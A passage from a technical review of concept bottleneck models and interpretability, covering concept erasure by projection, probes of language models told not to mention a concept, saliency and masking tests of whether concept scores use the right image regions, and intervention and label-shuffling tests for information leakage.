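Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues say the change better aligns human and machine reasoning. But frustration involves no comparison with the concept labels. The published results for these two tasks don't include β or concept error, so it isn't known whether the sentiment or plumage scores moved closer to their labels. Both measures would take little computation to obtain from the same models.

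### Removing a concept from a trained model

"Suppressing" a concept can mean several things. Leaving it out of the training labels, as in the experiments above, gives the model no supervision on it, but the model can still learn it. Removing a direction from the activations changes a model that has already learned the concept. An instruction not to mention the concept changes only the input, not the model's weights or its ability to represent the concept.

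The usual way to remove a direction is orthogonal projection. If v is a direction of length 1 and h is a list of activations, the new activations are

h′ = h − (v · h)v,

which no longer vary along v. If the model reads another concept along a direction w, also of length 1, that concept's score changes by −(w · v)(v · h). Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and an input has an activation of 2 along v. The other concept's score then falls by 1.2, although nobody meant to change it. Only concepts at right angles to the removed one are safe.

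Removal changes the relations between other concepts too. In the earlier example of a frustrated triplet, two known concepts had a similarity of −0.2 to each other and similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to an unnamed direction. Treat these as ordinary cosines and project the unnamed direction out. The similarity between the known concepts becomes

(−0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ −0.72.

The two concepts now look like near-opposites. In the round world, subtracting from each distance everything that depth predicts linearly would leave perfect opposites, because the sum of the two distances is linear in depth. Erasing a hidden concept can therefore produce exactly the relation people expected, without anyone learning that the concept exists.

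*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal erasure as a change that alters the model's answer for every input with the target concept and for no other input. This is difficult in real networks because different concepts can activate the same neuron over overlapping ranges. The paper found this overlap in some neurons and also in features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate concepts. It proposes suppressing a neuron strongly only at activation values that clearly belong to the target concept.

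Most of the recent measurements of side effects come from image generators, whose developers want to erase copyrighted characters or nudity. *OrthoEraser* (2026) found that simple suppression of a concept barely changed most neurons but caused large shifts in those coupled to harmless content. Its method makes the change orthogonal to a set of protected features, which amounts to forcing w · v to zero for each of them. Features outside this set can still change. *ActErase* (2026) reports a more drastic case, in which erasing several concepts together, rather than nudity alone, almost stopped the generator from producing human figures. The paper suggests that each additional target increases the number of activations affected.

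*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures the damage separately for each retained concept, comparing a generator's pictures of Mickey, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators after Snoopy is erased with those from the original model. It uses the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the overall statistics of two sets of images differ. The paper's own method, CARE, reduced this distance for all five retained concepts. Erasing several characters at once was harder, and the removal of Mickey was weaker when other characters were also targets. This is a useful test of the pictures, but it can't show whether the generator's internal representations of "Pikachu" and "dog" still relate as they did. Where retained concepts have scores, computing β from those scores before and after an erasure would directly measure any change in that relationship.

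In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) used projection to test whether the concepts they had found in language models affected the models' answers. Across three text-classification tasks, removing a concept's direction changed confidence by 0.47 to 0.73 in RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned for those tasks, and by 0.03 to 0.12 in Llama 2, which was only prompted. A small change could mean that the model doesn't use the concept or that it holds the same information in other directions. A large change shows that the direction mattered, but some of the effect may come from damage the projection did to other concepts, and confidence alone can't separate the two effects.

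### Telling a language model not to mention something

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether language models have a similar problem. They wrote 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment," covering 17 concepts that included knives, passwords and self-harm. Each request had one version with no added instruction, one with an instruction to include the concept, and one with an instruction not to mention it. Other versions banned only a description of the concept or something unrelated. They then trained probes to detect each concept in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.

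The forbidden concepts were easy to detect. With activations averaged over all tokens, forbidden and absent concepts differed most in the first layer, where the average probe score was 0.16 for absent concepts, 0.79 for forbidden ones and 0.76 for requested ones. Across the whole network, requested concepts scored highest, forbidden ones somewhat lower and absent ones far lower. The model therefore did not show the strong form of the human effect, in which forbidding a thought makes it more active than asking for it.

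The difference from absent concepts is not very surprising, because an instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear", and an average over all tokens includes them. A high score in the first layer may reflect mostly the prompt's wording. At the last token, where this matters less, the effect peaked in the first few layers and then faded, while requested concepts remained easy to detect. Forbidding "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" without naming the bear also raised the probe score, by up to 0.53, so the effect doesn't depend on repeating the name. But the description still puts the idea into the prompt.

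The effect on what the models wrote was small. Forbidden words appeared in none of the outputs, although the researchers excluded rule-breaking outputs from at least some of their analyses. The text was closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text written without any instruction, by 0.012 on their similarity scale. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Indirect bans had similar effects on the activations of Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but all three models are small and date from 2023 and 2024.

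Silence about a concept is thus poor evidence that a model has stopped representing it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to represent a forbidden topic in order to avoid it, but their probes can't establish this, because information can be present without being used. One test would be to project out the "white bear" direction while the instruction is in force. If the model relies on that direction to obey the instruction, it should then mention white bears more often.

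## Does the model recognise a concept from the right evidence?

A model can compute its "leg colour" score from a bird's head, and the score can still match its labels, carry no surplus information and relate correctly to every other concept. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because the labels record whether a concept is present but not where it is. Researchers check for this by mapping the pixels that influence a score, changing parts of the image that should not affect it, and hiding the parts that should.

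### Maps of influential pixels

A saliency map gives each pixel a value for its influence on a score. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral image to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it.

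Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) reported that their maps for "leg colour" missed the leg, but they relied on a few example photographs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) measured the error. Its most accurate bird model got 97% of its concepts right, but with layer-wise relevance propagation, the most influential pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the named part, in images 299 pixels wide. A pixel chosen at random would be on average about 114 pixels from the centre of such an image, and further from a part near the edge, so the maps did only modestly better than chance. The maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" also looked much alike.

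On the same model, Integrated Gradients put the peak about a third further away for most parts. A disagreement this large supports Margeloiu and colleagues' suspicion that the maps themselves may be at fault.

### Labels per species or per photograph

The bird labels are another possible cause. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. Male and female mallards therefore share one set of labels despite looking different, and a bird keeps its "white tail" label even when a branch covers the tail. A model can get every label right by identifying the species and listing its usual attributes, so it can predict "leg colour" without looking at the legs.

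Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) replied to the saliency findings in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using images of three playing cards. Each card was a concept, and every card named in the labels was visible. When the cards were drawn at random from a full pack, the saliency maps were mostly correct: for most concepts, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the right one. For a network trained without concept labels, the share was 30% to 40%, close to the one third expected by chance.

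The researchers then used only six fixed hands, made from 11 cards, so some cards, such as the two and four of hearts, always appeared together. For most cards, relevance no longer fell on the right card, yet concept accuracy was 99.99%, slightly higher than with random cards. The four of clubs and the four of spades, which each appeared in two hands, were exceptions. Appearing in more than one hand did not always help, though. The five of diamonds appeared in three, and its relevance could still fall on the five of clubs.

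These labels were correct for every image, so the fixed combinations must have caused the failure. If two cards always appear together, each one perfectly predicts the other, so accurate labels can't teach the model which pixels belong to which name.

The evidence from real images is less clear. Furby and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays with separate labels for each image, and the maps for different findings looked different. Models trained on subsets with a single common combination of findings produced nearly identical maps for every finding. But even with separate labels, less than 40% of the relevance typically fell inside the areas radiologists outlined, and the models trained on subsets did better for "lung opacity". The subsets were also far smaller, with as few as 636 images compared with 223,414, so the labels were not the only difference.

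*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species-level concept labels with the original annotations of each bird photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reproduced the annotations of every photograph would therefore reach only about 82% concept accuracy on the standard benchmark, where the CBM and CEM in this study reached about 95%. Some of the disagreement is probably annotation error, since a single crowd worker labelled each photograph, so a model that identified every visible concept correctly might score above 82%. But much of the accuracy above that level probably comes from recognising the species.

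Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so that they could see where the score came from without a saliency method. Its concept accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 95.8% for a similar model that could use the whole image. The share of birds whose species a simple classifier could identify from the scores fell much further, from 72% to 43%.

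They then checked how often the patch behind a correctly predicted concept lay close to the named part. With species labels, it was close for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best guide to the species, and the scores for bodies, wings and tails came mostly from the head. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs. Labelling each photograph therefore reduces the problem that Margeloiu and colleagues found, but leaves it almost entirely unsolved for their original example, "leg colour".

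### Changing what should not matter

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call the smallest part of an input that is enough to determine a concept its local region. A model respects locality if changes outside that region leave the concept's score alone. Writing gⱼ(x) for the score of concept j on input x, they define

locality leakage = average over concepts of the largest |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

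where x′ can be any input that matches x inside the local region. An optimisation procedure searches for the change that does the most damage. Despite its name, this measure does not concern surplus information in the score.

Their second measure, locality intervention, uses the same formula but chooses x′ from real images in the dataset with the same label for concept j. Locality masking blanks out image regions instead. Relevant masking is the average change in a concept's score when its own region is masked, and irrelevant masking is the change when the region of another, non-overlapping concept is masked. A model that uses the right evidence should score high on relevant masking and low on irrelevant masking.

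Their synthetic images contain a triangle or a square at each position, chosen independently, so the shape at one position gives no clue to the shape at another. Networks of three to seven layers all learned these concepts perfectly, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every case and above 0.9 for seven layers. Early stopping, penalties on large weights and training on adversarial examples did not reduce the leakage to a low level without lowering accuracy. The table compares three types of model on these images, on the bird photographs and on COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes.

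| Data | Model | Locality leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds (CUB) | CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB) | CEM | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds (CUB) | ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes (COCO) | CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
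| Scenes (COCO) | CEM | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes (COCO) | ProbCBM | – | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs partly because of their lower locality leakage. The masking results on the same synthetic images favour the CBM instead. Hiding the wrong shape barely changed the CBM's scores, but it changed the CEM's almost as much as hiding the right one did. Locality leakage measures the worst change an optimiser can find, and neural networks are generally vulnerable to such changes. The CBM's leakage of 1.000 therefore doesn't show that it uses the wrong shape on ordinary images.

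On birds, masking the right part affected every model's scores almost the same as masking a wrong one. The changes were also small, at 0.113 for the CBM. By comparison, a concept might be present in a fifth of photographs, and a model might score it correctly as 1 or 0 when it can see the part but fall back on 0.2 when it can't. Masking the part would then change the score by 0.8 for birds with the concept and by 0.2 for the others, an average of 0.32.

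More varied training data helped. When the training set included half of the available concept combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on synthetic images and 0.14 on birds and scenes, which fits the playing-card results. The measure is harder to interpret on photographs, because two birds with the same label also differ in the part itself. One wing may be spread and the other folded, so their scores could reasonably differ.

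The oracle and niche impurity scores (OIS and NIS) did not detect these failures. Locality leakage varied widely across networks of different depths, but the OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47, values that suggest clean concepts. Both scores compare learned concepts with labels on unaltered images. A concept score that is right on all of those images can contain exactly the same information as the label, whichever pixels it came from, so only changing the input can show which pixels the model used.

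### Hiding the named part

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of one bird. After they removed the bird's head from the photograph, the probability was still 82.7%.

Saralajew and colleagues ran this kind of test on tens of thousands of image–concept pairs, blurring the named part each time. The CEM's concept scores fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet its species prediction changed in 19% of cases, so the blur removed evidence that the model used, even though the concept scores barely changed.

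The comparison with an unrelated part matters because any blur or black patch makes a photograph unusual, which alone can change a score. Separating the results by part also helps, because an average can hide weak responses. The patch-based model's scores, which range from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, but by 0.755 for head concepts and only 0.135 for the rest.

Hiding a part also provides a check on saliency maps. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) used these maps to compute a concept trustworthiness score, which measures how often the annotated part lies inside a fixed-size box around the map's peak. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, used a looser version, in which the box covers about a sixth of the image and only has to touch the part. On birds, twelve existing methods scored between 22% and 56%. The model that the 2024 paper designed to do well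 on this measure scored 28%, though with a different underlying network from the original.

Yan and colleagues trained their own model, EA-CBM, with annotations of where each part is, and it scored 98%. Without the training terms that use these annotations, the score fell to 18%, but the model's ability to rank birds with a concept above those without it hardly changed. A model can therefore predict a concept about equally well whether the concept's map peaks in the right place or the wrong one.

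Even a well-placed map doesn't prove that the concept score depends on the part. One of EA-CBM's training terms trains the model so that each concept score falls when its own region is hidden and stays the same when another region is hidden. Leaving this term out barely affected how well the maps were placed, changing the trustworthiness score by at most about one percentage point on six datasets. But without the term, hiding the right region lowered the concept score by an average of only 0.10 to 0.84 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.20 to 3.26 with it. A score can depend only weakly on the part despite a well-placed map because the network mixes information from across the image before it produces the map, so a high value at the leg may partly reflect the head.

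Annotating parts is expensive, but the model still beat all twelve methods on all six datasets when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and part annotations.

### How a network organises its evidence

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, by Huang and colleagues, looks for the problem inside the network. Image networks contain filters, units that respond to a visual pattern wherever it appears. The paper proposes that a concept has integrity if it is supported by a coherent group of filters that are not scattered across the network.

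To measure this, the researchers average each filter's activity over the image and correlate it with every concept label, ignoring the sign of the correlation. They then sort the filters into 16 groups, each made up of filters whose activity rises and falls together. They assign each group the concept with which its filters correlate most strongly on average.

Group coherence compares each filter's correlation with its group's concept to its strongest correlation with any concept. A filter in the "black wing" group that has a correlation of 0.4 with "black wing" and 0.5 with "black tail" contributes 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The score averages these ratios within each group and then across groups. Concept coverage starts from a concept instead. If ten filters correlate strongly with "black wing" and four of them are in its main group, coverage for that concept is 0.4. The concept integrity score is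 the geometric mean of the two averages,

integrity = √(group coherence × concept coverage),

so a model with a coherence of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.4 has an integrity of 0.57. AwA2, in the table, is a set of animal photographs.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Coherence | Coverage | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | CBM | 0.908 | 0.610 | 0.409 | 0.500 |
| Birds (CUB) | CEM | 0.915 | 0.759 | 0.172 | 0.362 |
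| Faces (CelebA) | CBM | 0.911 | 0.789 | 0.148 | 0.341 |
| Faces (CelebA) | CEM | 0.913 | 0.779 | 0.173 | 0.367 |
| Animals (AwA2) | CBM | 0.933 | 0.681 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Animals (AwA2) | CEM | 0.941 | 0.717 | 0.174 | 0.353 |

On birds, the CEM is slightly more accurate than the CBM but has lower integrity, because the filters relevant to each concept are spread over many groups. On faces, the CEM is again slightly more accurate, but this time it has higher integrity, so accuracy doesn't determine integrity. However, every figure comes from a single training run, so the gap of 0.026 on faces could easily be noise. Integrity also depends heavily on the number of groups. For a third model, trained to keep its filters in tight groups, integrity on birds ranged from 0.69 with 8 groups to 0.38 with 64.

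The researchers hid the background of each photograph to test whether integrity predicts how much accuracy a model loses. The bird CBM's concept accuracy fell from 0.908 to 0.853, or about six more wrong concepts per bird, and its task accuracy fell from 0.653 to 0.360. The model with tight filter groups had the highest integrity on all three datasets and the smallest relative falls in both kinds of accuracy. But integrity did not predict whether the CBM or the CEM would lose less accuracy. Across the three datasets and two kinds of accuracy, the one with higher integrity had the smaller fall in three of six comparisons. The special training of the model with tight filter groups may have made it more robust for a reason other than its integrity.

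Huang and colleagues acknowledge that integrity does not establish that the filters respond to the intended evidence. It can't, because the calculation averages each filter's activity over the image, which discards where the activity occurred. When concepts are labelled by species, a filter that responds to a distinctive head can correlate strongly with "leg colour", and a coherent group of such filters would have high integrity.

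### When context is legitimate evidence

All these tests assume that a concept should depend on its own part of the image. But an ornithologist who can't see a bird's tail may still correctly infer its colour from the species. Raman and colleagues found that even large masks over the tail barely changed confident predictions of its colour and shape. They suggest that the training photographs may be responsible, since when something blocks the view of the tail in a photograph, a model can predict its colour only from the rest of the bird.

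Whether it is an error to use a bird's head as evidence of a white tail depends on what the concept means. Labels for each species fit the meaning "this bird has a white tail", and the head is good evidence for that. The head is poor evidence when each photograph has its own label, because the meaning is then closer to "a white tail is visible here". A person who checks a score against the picture will usually assume this second meaning. Even then, a region can be too small to be good evidence. When Saralajew and colleagues shrank the patches from 33 to 9 pixels, concept accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, because such small patches can't show a shape or a pattern.

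Relying on context is much harder to defend when the part is visible and contradicts it. Bader and colleagues tested this with their altered birds, such as the blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time, so it was clearly visible. The best model in their comparison, a CEM, recognised it 45.7% of the time, although the models reached up to 96.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. Changing a part is therefore a more decisive test than hiding it, because a model that guesses sensibly about hidden tails should still change its answer when it can see a tail of the wrong colour.

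Such a test also needs to check that the model drops the old attribute, and to report the two results separately. One model correctly left out the old attribute 91.6% of the time but found the new one only 11.2% of the time, which suggests it tended to answer "absent" whatever the picture showed.

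## Does the prediction depend on what the concepts mean?

A concept score can be based on the right evidence and still mislead people if the label head uses other information in the score. Researchers usually test the head by correcting the concepts and checking whether the task prediction improves. They can also remove the concepts' meaning and check whether the model fails, as it should if it relies on that meaning.

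### Drawing an intervention curve

An intervention curve plots a model's task accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. A researcher first records the accuracy with the model's own concept scores, then replaces one score for each input with the true value and records the accuracy again, repeating this until every concept is correct. Researchers often summarize the curve by its average height.

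The shape depends on the order of the corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared a random order with an uncertainty-based order, which always corrects the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. After five corrections on bird photographs, a stochastic CBM, which learns how concepts vary together, reached 76% task accuracy with the random order and 88% with the uncertainty-based order.

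The curve also depends on the labels. With the standard species-level bird labels, a full set of corrections nearly identifies the species. The four models in Park's main comparison averaged between 96% and 99% over their curves. Such a curve shows that the head can use the labels, but not that the labels describe what is visible in the photograph. When Park made a fifth of the corrections wrong, the hard CBM's average fell from 96% to 83%.

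### What a falling curve shows

In the version of the tumour example where grade matches recurrence for 75% of patients and the four-valued score encodes both, the model predicts recurrence perfectly. If someone replaces each score with the true 0 or 1, the head receives only the grade. No head can then exceed 75% accuracy, because a quarter of the patients at each grade have the less likely outcome.

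The curve therefore falls from 100% to 75% at best, and the lost 25 points must have come from information that the grade doesn't contain. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this difference, the model's task accuracy minus the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. The intervention score is zero here, as in the original example, so it would miss the leak.

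Parisini and colleagues regard poor performance under intervention as a perfectly specific sign of leakage, meaning it never occurs without leakage. That is certain only when the model performs better before intervention than the true concepts allow. If it starts lower, its performance can fall for other reasons.

Park trained a hard CBM with 3% of the concept labels for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.5% with 50 corrections. But its average accuracy over all 143 concepts was 86.2%, so its accuracy must later have dropped below the starting point. A hard CBM's head can't use extra information in the precise size of a score. The "true" labels in this test came from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and mistakes in them may have caused some of the head's wrong predictions.

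A dip in the middle of the curve is even weaker evidence. Suppose the label is "exactly one of two concepts is present", and a hard model wrongly detects both in an image that has neither. The two errors cancel, so the prediction is right. Correcting one concept makes the prediction wrong, and correcting the other makes it right again.

Such dips matter in practice because people rarely check every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes harm after some corrections from harm after all of them. It proposes that no further correction should raise the expected task loss. In its experiments, incomplete concept sets were associated with more harm, and even models trained to do well after full correction could get worse when only some concepts had been corrected.

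### Why a rising curve does not rule out leakage

Correcting a score removes any error along with any surplus information, and the curve shows only the net effect. Suppose 60% of the tumour slides are too blurred to read. The model can only guess on those, but on the clear slides you can infer both grade and recurrence from its score. Its task accuracy is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. Replacing every score with the true grade raises this to 75%, so the curve rises even though the score leaks recurrence on every clear slide.

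Parisini and colleagues accept this limit and add that CEMs with more leakage may respond better to interventions than other CEMs. Among leaky models trained on 22 of the bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that some improved under intervention and others didn't. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model with low measured leakage improved when its concepts were corrected, while the comparison model CT-CBM got worse. The improvement is consistent with the low leakage score, but it couldn't have shown on its own that leakage was low.

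Researchers can also replace the concept scores with wrong values, which would have no effect on a head that didn't use the scores. When Huang and colleagues made every bird concept wrong, their model with tight filter groups lost more accuracy than a CEM did. They call this responsiveness and warn against treating it as a direct measure of leakage. If a head uses leaked information in a score, its output would also change when someone overwrites that score.

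### Training on shuffled concept labels

Park ran a more direct test by breaking the link between concepts and images before training. Each training image's complete list of concept labels went to another image at random. This preserved the labels' frequencies and usual combinations but removed any information about the image or its class. Park then retrained each model with the same settings. If a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should drop to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

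| Model | Task accuracy, true labels | Task accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Latent class CBM (Park's own) | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 64.3% | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |

The label-free CBM learns its concept scores by imitating CLIP's similarity between each image and each concept's name. It lost no accuracy when Park shuffled those similarities. Its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after 50 concept corrections, which also pointed to leakage. The hard CBM's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% once all 892 concepts were correct. The corrected labels therefore contained enough information to improve predictions, but the label-free model's head couldn't use that information.

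The shuffling test examines a retrained model, so it shows what a design allows, not how much the original model leaked. The label-free CBM normally discards concepts it fails to learn, but Park had to switch this safeguard off because it would have removed every concept. The good result for Park's own model is not very surprising, since that model passes only zeros and ones to its head. The comparison leaves out the soft CBM, which would have been a harder and more informative case.

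### Predicting with meaningless concepts

The label-free CBM probably passed class information through meaningless concepts because its concept layer and its head are both linear. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If the image features are f, the concept layer computes W₁f and the head computes W₂W₁f, which is the single matrix W₂W₁ applied to f.

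Suppose the label depends on f₁ − f₂, and two arbitrary concepts have the scores s₁ = 2f₁ + f₂ and s₂ = f₁ + f₂. Then 2s₁ − 3s₂ = f₁ − f₂, so a linear head can recover the label whatever the concepts are called. This requires enough concepts, since a few scores can't preserve every feature. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that if the concept layer is wide enough, a linear head can do this even when the layer's weights are random.

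Tapli and colleagues tested linear models on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using concepts that had nothing to do with the pictures. One set of concepts came from a Wikipedia page on Roman law, and another was 2,500 random strings such as "hboxpfschan". The models were still more than 85% accurate, compared with 91% for a linear classifier without concepts. When a non-linear step was added to the concept encoder, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The researchers recommend that every study compare relevant concepts with irrelevant ones.

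The non-linear step only partly solves the problem. That model was about 85% accurate with relevant concepts, so it must still have been about 60% accurate with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing. Its scores may still have contained no more than their labels. The label for a random string is its similarity to the image according to a vision-language model, which varies with the content of the image. Thousands of such measurements can describe an image in detail even if none of them means anything to a person.

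Chance is therefore the right benchmark for shuffled labels, because they contain no information about the image. Results with irrelevant concepts should be compared with results from meaningful concepts rather than with chance.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity, convert the similarities into probabilities and compute the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is about 4.61 (using natural logarithms). On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On the bird photographs, however, it was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check depends on what the vision-language model can recognise, so high entropy may reflect the model's poor recognition of birds more than any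 fault in the attributes.

### How much of the bird accuracy comes from the concepts?

The 75% ceiling in the tumour example has a rough counterpart in the bird data. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the species from each photograph's original concept annotations, without the image. The best one was right 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for CBMs and CEMs commonly exceed 70%. The researchers treat their figure as a reference point rather than a strict limit. The annotations are noisy, and an image model can legitimately use degrees of a property that a yes-or-no annotation leaves out.

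To find the source of the additional accuracy, they trained linear probes to identify the species from each model's concept scores. The last column of the table shows the results with the same scores rounded to yes or no.

| Concept labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Per species | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
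| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With labels for each photograph, the CEM was 15 points more accurate than its visible scores could explain. A probe on its concept vectors reached 68.6%, so the vectors held the missing information. Someone reading only the scores would miss much of what the CEM used.

The CBM's scores account for nearly all of its accuracy, but they contain more information about the species than the annotations do. Even when rounded to yes or no, the scores identified the species 52% of the time, well above the 37.5% possible with the annotations themselves. The model's disagreements with the annotations must therefore carry information about the species, which fits the earlier evidence that models infer concepts from the species.

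Joint training adds to the problem. When Saralajew and colleagues added the task loss to the training of their patch-based model, a probe's accuracy on the model's scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Some other differences in the audit have less clear causes, because replacing the whole-image network with a patch-based one changes more than the visible area.

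These figures suggest that intervention could raise or lower the same bird model's accuracy, depending on which labels are used to correct it. Species labels nearly reveal the correct answer. Photograph labels would give the head only enough information for about 37% accuracy, far below the two models' starting accuracies of 58% and 68%. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions, so this remains a prediction.

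### When replacing scores with labels lowers accuracy

Shi and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy does not show that a concept layer is meaningless. Their model scores each concept for the image and for each class name, then picks the class that matches best on its top five concepts. Replacing the image's scores with yes-or-no concept labels from an object detector lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 49.4% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and from 76.5% to 58.6% on bird images.

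They give three reasons the scores could still be meaningful. The replacement discards how strongly each concept is present, it gives the model inputs unlike those it saw in training, and it treats everything the detector missed as absent. So they tried gentler edits.

| Edit to the image's concept scores | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 76.5% |
| Replace all scores with yes-or-no labels | 49.4% | 58.6% |
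| Keep scores for concepts labelled present, set the rest to zero | 50.7% | 52.5% |
| Add a moderate amount to concepts labelled present | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Add the same amount to randomly permuted concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |

The permuted additions are a control to test whether the fall under full replacement happened because the scores are meaningless or because the replacement was crude. They keep the number of edits for each image and the overall frequency of the labels, but apply each label to the wrong concept. If the names were arbitrary, the correct additions would do no better than the permuted ones. The correct additions did better by 6 points on ImageNet and 30 on birds, so the fall doesn't prove that the scores are meaningless.

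However, the control can't show that the scores are free of leakage. The "high grade" score in the tumour example also reveals recurrence, but it would pass the control because the head does respond to the grade.

Keeping the original scores for concepts labelled present recovered only about one point on ImageNet and made the result worse on birds, so lost magnitudes explain little of the fall. Most of the fall seems to come from setting the other concepts to zero.

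Shi and colleagues had the detector look only for concepts listed for the image's true class. In a separate ImageNet test, removing the concepts outside that list raised accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. The damage must therefore come mainly from concepts that the detector looked for but didn't report. Either the detector overlooked them, or the model gives high scores to a class's usual concepts whether or not the image shows them.

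A human audit supports the claim that the labels are incomplete. People judged that 72.9% of a sample of high-scoring concepts outside the list were in the image. But the audit covered only concepts that the detector had reported or had never looked for. It left out concepts that the detector had looked for but not reported, which seem to have caused most of the damage.

The class-specific lists create another difficulty, because the labels contain information about the correct class. Raising the scores of the labelled concepts would push the model towards that class even if each score meant only "typical of this class". Permuting the labels removes both this information and the labels' meaning, so the control can't separate their effects.

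A cleaner test would label every concept without using the class, then set each score to its typical value for images with or without the concept. Park did almost exactly this with the label-free CBM, using CLIP's labels for every concept in every image and replacing scores with averages from training images with the same label. The label-free model's accuracy still fell sharply, while the hard CBM improved with the same labels. Lost magnitudes or uninformative labels can't easily explain that result, so leakage is the most likely cause.

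## Can meaning be tested when no person has labelled the concepts?

Park's test of the label-free CBM used concept labels from CLIP, not from people. Almost every score described so far compares a learned concept with a true one, so someone must have recorded which concepts each input contains. Knab and colleagues point out that developers rarely have such records. They also separate what a concept means from how a model detects it, and labels normally connect the two. Without labels from people, developers can get them from another model or a different dataset, and some train on the task alone.

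### Labels from another model

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues trained CBMs on the same named concepts but varied the source of the labels. The labels came from the dataset itself, CLIP, Grounding DINO (which detects whatever a text describes), or LLaVA (which answers questions about images).

The quality of these labels depended heavily on the images. On pictures of birds, 97% of the concepts Grounding DINO reported were correct, and it found 90% of the concepts present. On synthetic pictures of solid objects, LLaVA scored 13% on both measures. Each of these pictures has only five of the 42 concepts, so random guesses would be correct about 12% of the time.

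The table shows how the resulting models performed. The CLIP rows are for the label-free CBM.

| Images | Source of concept labels | Concept AUC | Task F1 | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid objects | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Solid objects | CLIP | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Solid objects | Grounding DINO | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Solid objects | LLaVA | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Faces (CelebA) | Dataset | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
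| Faces (CelebA) | CLIP | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
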